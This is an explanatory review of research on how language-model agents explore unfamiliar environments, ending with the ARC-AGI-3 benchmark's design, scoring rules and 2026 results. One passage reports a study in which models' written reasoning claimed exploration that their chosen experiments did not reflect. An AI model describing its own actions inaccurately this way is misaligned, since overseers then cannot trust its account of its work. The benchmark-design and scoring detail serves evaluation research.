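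The larger budget raised success from 17% to 78%, mostly because the agents tested more of the variables, but they still hardly ever held the other variables fixed while testing one. A written five-step procedure did more to change this. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task, and found exactly the right variables in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, scored 100%.

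Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability, though their results only partly fit this conclusion. Two other models also ran controlled experiments unprompted but scored only 60% and 53%, less than two of the three models that needed the procedure. Taking the initiative and doing the task well seem to be partly separate, as the earlier discussion of exploring on instruction suggests.

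Correct answers did not reliably show that an agent had found them through proper evidence, so a tester who looked only at answers would have credited some agents with discoveries they had not made. In one comparison, the two weakest models settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes with proper evidence, yet they named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of tasks.

### When the rule changes

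Each machine described so far follows a single rule throughout. Alderete and colleagues, at the company Amigo AI, built one whose rule changes without warning. At first, the machine lights up when objects A and B are used together. After a set number of successes, it responds only to C, D and E together. The agent has five objects and 75 steps, and must report the rule that holds when it submits its answer.

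The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with two scaffolded versions. One had a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, step back to consider the evidence, and verify. The other had both the plan and monitors. After at least ten steps, a smaller model began to rate how strongly the record suggested that a rule had worked for a while and then stopped. If the rating was high enough, the software added a new stage to the plan and told the agent to investigate what had changed.

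Among the games in which the change occurred and the machine lit again afterward, the model on its own found the new rule in 22 of 30, the version with the plan in 31 of 33, and the version with plan and monitors in 41 of 43. In each of its eight failures, the model on its own named all five objects as causes. It had evidently detected that the old answer no longer worked but had not narrowed down the new one.

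The monitors instead made agents less likely to submit an outdated answer. Agents with only the plan explored systematically enough to trigger the change in 94% of games, but in 28% they then submitted the old answer before they had lit the machine again. With the monitors, this happened in 6%. Over all 50 games for each version, the bare model was correct in 70%, the plan alone in 68%, and the plan and monitors together in 90%.

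Alderete and colleagues describe the early submissions as a trap, because the agent has not yet seen evidence of the new rule. But they count only the times when the machine lit. An agent could have tried A and B again, seen the machine stay dark, and submitted its old answer anyway. That would explain how a monitor that responds to such failures could help.

The paper calls this process hypothesis-space restructuring, meaning that the agent comes to consider new kinds of rule. The restructuring came largely from the designers, who wrote a monitor for changes of rule and then tested the agent on one. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that the possible revisions were fixed in advance. Another monitor looked for machines that work only some of the time. It went off in 77% of games with a machine that lit on 70% of correct attempts. Knowing what kind of rule to look for did not give the agent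 a method for finding it, and all three versions of the agent solved about three quarters of those games.

### The limits of small tasks

These tasks are useful because the tester has a complete list of possible rules, only 32 in the nexiom game, and can calculate the most informative next test, which nobody can do when the task is to repair a large program. People can also play the same games in a few minutes, so the models' scores can be compared with theirs.

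But a short list of possible rules leaves out much of what makes an environment unfamiliar, because the player rarely has to think of a new kind of rule. In one of the Amigo AI experiments, the same two objects lit the machine only if they were placed on it in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved every ordinary AND and OR game, solved 20% of these games, and 30% with the full scaffold. All the agents had solved the order problem in an earlier version, so the result depends heavily on the details of the game. Still, perfect scores on AND and OR games are evidently weak evidence of how a model will cope with other rules.

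GX-Chen's prompts also narrow the task by describing the model as a curious agent, setting the goal of finding the blickets and recommending efficient exploration. A good score is therefore evidence that the model can explore well when asked, but almost no evidence about whether it would explore unasked.

Blicket experiments are also in the models' training text. Yiu and colleagues found in 2023 that some models cited the researchers' own blicket articles as the source of their answers. The puzzle is still easy to recognise when the objects are called "nexioms", and a model can still apply the standard advice to vary one thing at a time when the variables have random names. This familiarity weakens the evidence from a success much more than the evidence from a failure, because a model that has read about controlled experiments and still does not run one has a real problem with gathering information.

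A language model may even write that it is exploring when it is not. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines models that choose batches of biochemical experiments, a task much closer to real research. The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Another model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore. These ratings had no correlation with how new or unusual the chosen experiments were, and only a weak correlation with how much new ground the experiments covered.

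## Language models searching for hidden rewards and rules

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options that pay out at different rates, which a player can learn only by trying them. The green and red buttons described earlier were a small example. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt and 500 presses, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it in over 60% of runs. With some other prompts, it kept pressing all five buttons about equally often instead of settling on the best one. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, room to reason, and a running summary of each button's average payout. Measuring winnings alone could miss poor exploration. Over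 100 presses, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt had higher median winnings than two standard bandit algorithms, although in five of its ten runs it never pressed the best button in the second half.

In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. For exploitation, they showed models a finished record of presses and payouts and asked which button had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long records, while GPT-5 mini was always right. Part of GPT-4's trouble in 2024 was therefore that it could not reliably tell from its results which button was best, which would explain why the running summary helped. In harder puzzles, where the best button depended on numbers on a screen, a simple linear regression still beat every model, including GPT-5.2. The models were good at one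 part of exploration, picking a few promising options from a vast set, such as all the possible titles for a research paper.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that when models could think before answering, their directed exploration (a preference for options they knew little about) rose to human levels in bandit tasks with fixed payout rates. It stayed below human levels when the rates changed over time.

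### Settling too early

Newer models can still stop looking too soon when the environment contains traps. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search tasks in which mediocre solutions are easy to find but the best one is hard to find. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one very high, narrow peak. In another, it explores a branching tree where some branches give good values at first and then hardly improve. The score is the best value found, so looking elsewhere can't lower it.

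With 36 queries, GPT-5 found points worth 85% of the maximum on the curve and 58% in the tree. Programs a few lines long scored 94% on both. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers who designed the traps also decided how much these programs explored. The program for the curve, for example, spent 80% of its queries on widely spread points. GPT-5 mini did worse on both searches with reasoning switched on than with it off.

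Better evidence that the models commit early comes from dividing the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help a perfect searcher in these tasks, but it did help the models, presumably because starting again let them search beyond the branch or peak they had already settled on.

### Feature World and Alchemy

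Sawyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a simple search with one that required learning over many rounds. In the simple search, called Feature World, a model chooses among objects that differ in features such as colour and shape, and a hidden feature earns a reward. If a blue cube earns nothing, the model can rule out "blue" and "cube", so its next choice should be neither blue nor a cube. The researchers gave each model as many choices as a perfect information gatherer could ever need and recorded how often it found a rewarding object within that limit.

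When a single feature earned the reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the perfect program. Gemini 1.5 was close behind, and GPT-4o fell further behind as the number of colours grew. The task was harder when the reward required two features together, because an unrewarded blue cube then ruled out only that pairing. Most models did much worse, though Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal throughout. With more than seven colours, GPT-4o did no better than random choice.

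The researchers also tried a three-dimensional version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro watched video and told a person which objects to place on a conveyor belt. It chose objects efficiently but misread what it saw in 8 of 15 episodes. A tester who looked only at its final answers might have mistaken these vision errors for reasoning errors.

Alchemy, the harder environment, has stones, potions and a cauldron. Potions change the stones, and the agent scores by dropping valuable stones into the cauldron. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does. The agent gets new stones and potions in each of ten trials, but the chemistry stays the same, so experiments in early trials can help the agent score higher in later ones. Sawyer and colleagues scored models against a program that knows the chemistry. They also compared the models with a program that has no memory and dips stones in potions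 at random until one reaches the highest value.

Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, to a lesser extent, o4-mini beat the program with no memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not do significantly better than it. Reinforcement-learning agents in the original Alchemy study failed to meet this standard even after a billion practice episodes. None of the four models improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. In Gemini's case, this was because it learned enough in the first trial to do well at once, so measuring only improvement would penalise a fast learner.

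The researchers then asked the models to write a summary after each trial. Average scores rose for all four, and every model except o4-mini now improved over the episode. Telling the models the general principles of Alchemy in advance raised scores even more. Adding summaries to that advice made little difference, which suggests the models had used the summaries to work out much the same principles.

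A summary adds no new observations to the model's context, so the models had evidently gathered useful evidence and failed to use it. But a model that understands its evidence better may also choose better experiments, and the scores don't distinguish between these two effects. With only ten episodes per condition, some real improvement could also have gone undetected.

In a final test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. With summaries and some background information, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at first and then recovered fully. GPT-4o had learned the first chemistry well but did no better than the program with no memory after the change, which shows that a model can learn rules well and still struggle to replace them. Without the summaries and background information, the scores of Gemini and Claude collapsed too.

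### What a perfect exploiter could have earned

An agent that is exploring well may earn very little for the moment, which makes its own score a poor measure of exploration. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, instead ask how much a perfect exploiter could earn if it knew only what the agent had found so far. Regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's reward, then splits into two parts:

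R* − R = (R* − R_opt) + (R_opt − R)

Here R* is the best possible reward, R is the reward the agent earned, and R_opt is the reward the perfect exploiter could earn using the agent's record. The first bracket is the exploration gap, the reward the agent could not earn because it had not discovered enough. The second is the exploitation gap, the reward the agent could have earned from what it had discovered but did not.

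In an example from the paper, the best possible reward is 15. The agent first follows the best route it knows and earns 9, so its regret is 6, all of which is exploration gap. On the next attempt, it tries an unknown route and earns only 3, but it discovers something that would let a perfect exploiter earn 12. Its regret doubles to 12, while its exploration gap halves to 3.

Grams and colleagues tested models in a grid of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. The agent could collect up to three balls per episode, and the layout stayed the same across episodes. The prompt told the agent to explore. The table shows the gaps in the last episode as shares of the best possible reward, along with the share of rooms visited. All the models are from 2024, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

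| Player | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than o1-mini but discovered much less. It found some good balls and kept collecting them, and its exploration gap was hardly smaller than that of random moves. GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same regret for nearly opposite reasons.

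The exploitation gap is harder to interpret than the exploration gap. An agent that follows an instruction to explore will pass up rewards it knows about, so a large exploitation gap may reflect obedience rather than incompetence. The perfect exploiter also uses the agent's whole record, so an agent gets credit for discoveries it has since lost track of. The tester must be able to calculate the best possible route, which is feasible in a small grid but rarely outside one.

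One result counts against the weak form of the proposal, which would be false if scores on familiar tasks predicted exploration. Across the eleven models, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had significantly smaller exploration gaps. But the models ranged from 7 billion parameters to the leading systems of the time, and almost any two abilities will correlate over such a range. The correlation still allows large differences among the strong models, such as the one between o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

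### Sorting errors on a partly visible map

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) classify an agent's mistakes from its moves alone, without assuming any particular strategy. Their agent walks around a grid and learns about a square only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete either one or all of several others first. An agent that finds a task before meeting its requirements must come back later. The tasks have random names such as "B4KD", so the agent cannot guess which tasks depend on which.

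At each step, the right kind of action depends on what the agent has found:

| Situation | Right kind of action |
|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Explore |
| The final goal is ready | Go to it |
| Another task is ready and no unvisited squares remain | Go to that task |
| Another task is ready and unvisited squares remain | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful square nor brings the agent closer to one. Under this rule alone, an agent could pace between two useful squares forever without making an error, since each move brings it closer to one of them. When there are several useful squares, the researchers therefore also count some kinds of repetition since the agent last made progress as errors, such as closing a loop or using the same passage a third time. They label each error by the situation in which it occurred. If either kind of action would have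 been right, the move counts as both kinds of error.

Of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. This gap is partly due to the task, because an agent that never finds the necessary squares has few chances to exploit anything.

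Park and colleagues then had the harness keep a list of visited squares, reachable unvisited squares and tasks that were ready. Every item on the list followed from what the agent had already seen.

| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 with list | 93% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
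| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with list | 89% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

Exploration errors fell by more than four fifths in both models, so most of them had come from poor record-keeping rather than a lack of curiosity or a bad plan. The measure is also narrower than its name suggests, because an agent that swept the grid row by row would make few exploration errors without considering where the tasks were likely to be.

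Meaningful names affected the two models differently. On four maps about cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time with random names and 45% with names such as "Tomato Pasta". It also explored better, apparently because it could guess what to look for. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with both kinds of names, but made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors when the names had meaning. A test that used only familiar names would partly measure what each model already knew about cooking.

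Record-keeping still matters for newer models. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) describes a task from August 2026 in which agents move around a canvas and see only part of it at a time. Gemini 3.6 Flash spent 16% of its moves returning to places it had already seen when it had a written description, but only 6% when it had a grid map instead. In the harder version of the task, GPT-5.6 Terra spent 46% of its moves on revisits even with the map. Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly and made few revisits with either the map or the description.

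### Exploring before the goal is known

In most of these tasks the agent knows what it is looking for. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, which is closer to the machine with eight unlabelled buttons. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and versions of old arcade games. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward, and can reset it at any time. It then takes one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene, identifying when one of the world's rules changed, or bringing about a given arrangement of objects. The agent knows in advance which type of test is coming but not the details, so its exploration has some purpose.

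Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. They report that humans did better in every world and on every type of test. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile among the twenty people who tried it. On problems marked right or wrong, humans therefore get full marks if only about five of the twenty succeed. If all twenty guessed among the six options in the hidden-scene test, three or four would be correct on average. The researchers chose this standard because many online participants made little effort, but each model had only one attempt at each problem. The results are therefore good evidence that attentive people could solve these problems, but much weaker evidence about how far the models were behind a typical person.

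People reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people also repeated much more of what they had just done than the models did, which would let them change one thing at a time. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people were testing hypotheses, but acknowledge they have not shown that this caused the better scores. Resetting alone was evidently not enough, because o3 reset all but three of the worlds and still did worse than the composite.

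The models also had trouble drawing conclusions from what they observed. In the hidden-scene test, they sometimes answered by the rules they had learned even after noticing that the scene contradicted them. AutumnBench would need a control like the one in the blicket game, where models worked from another player's record, to show how much of the gap came from this problem and how much from poor exploration.

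### What a single success rate hides

To succeed in these tasks, an agent must both find the evidence and use it, so a weakness in one can cancel out a strength in the other. In Guiomar and Torre's experiment, for example, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player has between 2 and 15 presses to find the 90% button. Perfect play would succeed in 67.8% of games, while people and GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning each succeeded in about 61%.

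The researchers then calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right with each player's evidence. Any gap between that rate and 67.8% must come from the player's choice of presses, and the rest of the player's losses from its conclusions. Every model lost more than people did through its choice of presses, so GPT-5 mini must have made up for weaker evidence with better conclusions. Averaged over eight models, the benefit of extended reasoning was 10.9 percentage points for conclusions and 3.0 for the choice of presses. A tester with only the success rates would have seen that models were catching up with people, but not that they had caught up mainly in drawing conclusions.

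A perfect score can also hide differences in how much models explore. On the grid maps, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head for the goal across squares it already knew, even when an unexplored route was just as short. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new squares on the way. The extra knowledge didn't help, because the game ended at the goal. If the tester had set a second goal on the same map, Gemini would probably have had an advantage, like the mice that kept exploring their maze after finding the water.

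The right remedy also depends on which ability failed. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated search. Three models spent most of their measurements re-testing candidates that already looked good. In one version of the task, another model relied on single readings that might have been good by chance, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing and, on real protein data, led two of them to much better choices. But a model that moves on too quickly needs a reason to repeat measurements, which such a list does not provide.

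## How ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. The foundation's designers made every game by hand, and players get no instructions or stated goal. In most of the experiments so far, the player knew what to look for and the hidden rule came from a short list, but neither is true of these games. The leading models scored below 1% at launch. By December, one had reached 100% in one of the two test conditions, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

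### The games

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. AI models receive a five-sentence prompt saying that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win and how to submit an action, but not what winning involves.

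The 25 public games have between 6 and 10 levels each, 183 in all. The first level is deliberately easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes one of these games, ls20, in which the player moves through a maze and steps on a switch that changes an icon on the other side of the screen. A player who watches only the area around the moving piece will conclude that the switch did nothing.

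The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, divides the player's work into four components: exploration, modelling (building a world model), goal-setting (working out which future state to aim for), and planning and execution (including changing course when something unexpected happens).

In the game ls20, a player has to try the keys and the switch, work out how the switch relates to the icon, guess what the icon has to do with winning, and choose a path through the maze.

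The third component, "goal-setting," requires the agent to infer a goal rather than set one. The designers have chosen the winning state and the prompt tells the agent to win, although the technical report links this component to the agent's own drive. An agent that decided to visit every square of the maze instead would get no credit. Farrell and colleagues listed setting oneself new goals among the things that people do and language models don't, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be evidence against that claim.

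### Keeping the games new

The earlier ARC puzzles probably no longer met Chollet's standard that a test should be new to both the system and its developers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning correctly matched digits to the colours used in ARC puzzles, even though the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the colour code. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also train a model on millions of similar generated puzzles, which would leave the model little to work out in the hidden ones.

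ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones: 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for the ARC Prize Foundation's own competition. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The hidden games also use mechanics that are mostly absent from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. The semi-private games leave the foundation's computers whenever it tests a company's model. The companies agree not to keep the data, but the foundation acknowledges that some may leak over time.

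The foundation's documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. According to the technical report, the private games are significantly harder for both people and AI. But according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public set is harder than the semi-private one. The foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks, and that gap is difficult to interpret without knowing which set is harder.

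Even a secret game can resemble a familiar one, so the designers follow Chollet's advice to assume only what people seem to know from birth, which here includes simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They use no letters, numbers or pictures of things like keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code as its name because a descriptive name might reveal something about the game.

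These precautions make prior knowledge less useful but don't remove it. Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026), who built an agent for the benchmark, note in *Workspace Optimization* that language models have strong expectations from arcade and video games. These expectations save the agent many actions when they fit the game, but when they don't, the agent may keep interpreting new events as support for its first mistake.

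The designers use a rule of thumb about program length to keep the games different from one another. Two games are probably too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs put end to end. If each game takes a 200-line program, the pair fails the test only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. If a 210-line program solves both, the pair passes, even though solving the second game adds only ten lines. If the shortest programs for two games are 100 and 300 lines, the pair can never fail, because a program that solves both needs at least 300 lines and the limit is again 200. The rule therefore catches only near-copies, and the technical report describes no equivalent test against existing video games.

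The foundation also checks that agents are unlikely to win by luck. Its software plays a million random moves to make sure that they never complete any level after the first. It also maps levels as networks of states connected by actions, and uses the maps to calculate or estimate how often random play would win, which should be no more than 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 355 on the first level of ls20, well over the limit, but the designers accept some lucky wins on opening levels.

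Beating random play doesn't show that a program understands a game, because it can do so by searching systematically. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many different actions as they could, hoping to find a win. The winner used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and completed 18 levels. The foundation relies on its scoring to penalise this kind of search.

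### Rules against overfitting

The foundation tries to keep two kinds of preparation out of its official results. The first is task-specific overfitting, which means building a system with knowledge of the games it will be tested on. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. It said it would therefore never put scores on those games on its official leaderboard.

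Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this kind of game, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations or writing useful strategies into its harness. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote them. Its official tests give every model the same prompt and no extra tools. It now also publishes separate results for models using the memory features their developers provide for general use.

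The foundation can enforce these rules for harnesses because it runs the tests, but it has much less control over training. A company could train a model on games that imitate the benchmark's, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. The technical report says only that the foundation will discount such preparation as far as possible.

### From actions to a score

ARC-AGI-3 grades players by action efficiency, which compares the number of actions they take with the number people take. Time, computing power and risk are also resources, and the technical report calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by a single count. The count includes every move that affects the game, but not reasoning. It also includes level restarts, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

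The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first play. If an even number completed it, the baseline comes from the slower of the two in the middle. A level that the agent completes scores

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's count. A level that it does not complete scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

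Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent completes four of them:

| Level and weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column adds up to 2.5, so the agent scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%. It has completed 10/15 of the game by weight, or 66.7%.

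The technical report's formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.32, although the report's text gives a maximum of 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, apply the 1.15 cap after squaring, as does *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the score. This small difference can affect game scores near the top. Under the current rules, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels of the example could take up to 11 actions on the fifth and still get 100%. Under the technical report's formula, it could take up to 16.

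At launch, the baseline was the second-best person's action count, and no level could score above 100%. The foundation changed both rules in April because one unlucky early choice could make the baseline impossible to match, and one slow level could spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. It estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The update also included new versions of 15 public games, and Sarafian and colleagues report that the human baselines shifted. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not strictly comparable.

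Squaring makes the penalty for extra actions steep. An agent that takes one and a half times as many actions as the baseline gets 44% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. The foundation considers scoring without squaring too generous, because a player who needed twice as many actions would still get half marks. A forum user, momom2, objects that the penalty makes the score informative only near human level. This is a fair criticism of low scores. An agent that slowly learned the whole game, finishing every level with five times the baseline number of actions, would score 4%. That is less than the 4.8% for an agent that matched the baseline on the first of six levels and then got stuck, having learned very little of the game.

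Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily, but the weights reduce that penalty on early levels. If the agent in the example had taken 40 actions on level 1 and matched the baseline on the other four, it would have lost about 6 percentage points. If it had taken 40 actions on level 5 instead, it would have lost 31. An agent therefore benefits from experimenting on the first level and applying what it learns to later levels.

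To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn 4% at most. But an agent that reaches the limit also cannot play the later levels. If an agent needed 60 actions to understand the first level and could then match the baseline on the other four, it would score 93.5% without the limit. With the limit it would score zero, the same as an agent that learned nothing.

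### Exploring, seeing and planning in one number

Because the action count combines exploration with execution, agents that play very differently can get the same score. Suppose two agents each take 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10, so both score 25%. One spends 12 actions learning how the level works, then solves it in the minimum of 8. The other recognises the type of puzzle at once, tests nothing and takes a roundabout route. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues more generally that comparing an AI system's efficiency with people's describes the system's behaviour but does not establish what ability to adapt underlies it.

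The foundation estimates how many extra actions people need to explore each game. It compares the best first-time play with the fewest actions that someone who already knew the game would need. Researchers could compare agents with that minimum too, as the *Witness* benchmark does, but they would still have to look at individual moves to tell a useful experiment from a clumsy route.

A better way to separate the two is to give an agent the rules, like the manual for the button machine, and see whether it still fails. Banwait tried this once, with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a harder level of ls20. The model used up its actions on objects that did nothing when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions after a briefing on what each object was and how the level worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan but had misperceived the scene. However, the briefing also contained the rules,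 which a player is supposed to discover, so poor exploration would explain the result equally well.

Banwait's other comparison is better evidence about perception. On the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions, the same model hadn't finished after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. The rules and goal were equally hidden both times, so the format probably made the difference, though this was also a single trial. The foundation holds that perception doesn't limit the leading models, because the Duke harness succeeded with the standard format. But that harness let the model process its observations with Python code, so its success doesn't show how well a model reads the grid unaided. Human testers saw pictures, whereas a model given numbers may misread them and bump into walls, and its score would then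 wrongly suggest that it explores poorly.

Reasoning between moves doesn't count against the score, so an agent can think for an hour before acting or, if its harness allows, write a simulation of the game and try thousands of plans in it. People's thinking wasn't counted either, but they had at most 30 minutes per game. Leaving reasoning out of the score makes sense for a chemist whose experiments cost far more than the time spent planning them, but less so for an agent testing a web page, where another click costs almost nothing and an hour of computation may be expensive. The foundation publishes the cost of each run alongside the score, which gives readers some idea of how much reasoning the agent did.

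The games also leave out some of the difficulties of exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes their mechanics as deterministic and closed-ended. Because the same action in the same state always has the same result, one careful test can settle a question. In Everitt and colleagues' tower task, the readings were noisy, so players had to repeat their measurements. ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent knows when to do that. Nothing in the games changes while the agent waits, so the agent never has to decide whether it caused a change.

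Exploring more than winning requires can only lower an agent's score. The mice that kept patrolling their maze after finding the water would do badly here. An extra experiment helps an agent only if the result saves it actions later in the same game.

Before launch, the foundation expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could finish. It has since found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people or better. For such models, the score may depend mostly on whether they work out the game at all. This makes a high score better evidence of learning, but it doesn't show whether the agent learned from well-chosen experiments or a good guess.

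### What people scored

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100%, which means that at least two testers completed every level of each included game, not that everyone who tried a game finished it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with about ten people for each game, and revised or dropped games that were too hard. "100% solvable" is a fairly loose condition for including a game. If only one person in ten could solve a game, two or more out of ten testers would still solve it about a quarter of the time.

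Human results on the public games vary widely in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. Overall, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level complete. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its models were doing badly at the time, but ARC Prize's own count of completed games makes the estimate plausible. Using the technical report's graphs, momom2 estimated a range of 40% to 80%.

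The baseline is higher than the average because it leaves out everyone who failed. It also becomes more selective as a game goes on. On the first level of sp80 it reflects most of the players, but on the last it comes from the two who got that far. momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get a desired result. That is too harsh, since the foundation published its criteria and the step-by-step records that let others check them. But the headline compared AI systems' average score with a standard that most human plays did not meet.

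The human average probably understates what people can do. Testers earned a fixed $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and only $5 more for each game they completed, so they had little reason to persist with a hard one. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players could have continued for at least 20. Many testers may have given up on games they could have solved with more patience. They also earned nothing extra for using fewer actions, and OpenAI notes that models aren't told how the benchmark scores them.

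## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026 and the effect of memory

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Stronger models account for much of this rise, but memory also had a large effect, as the leading models of the autumn scored 16 to 48 percentage points higher when the harness kept more of their earlier work.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines two official harnesses for testing models. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

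| Month (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Below 1% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

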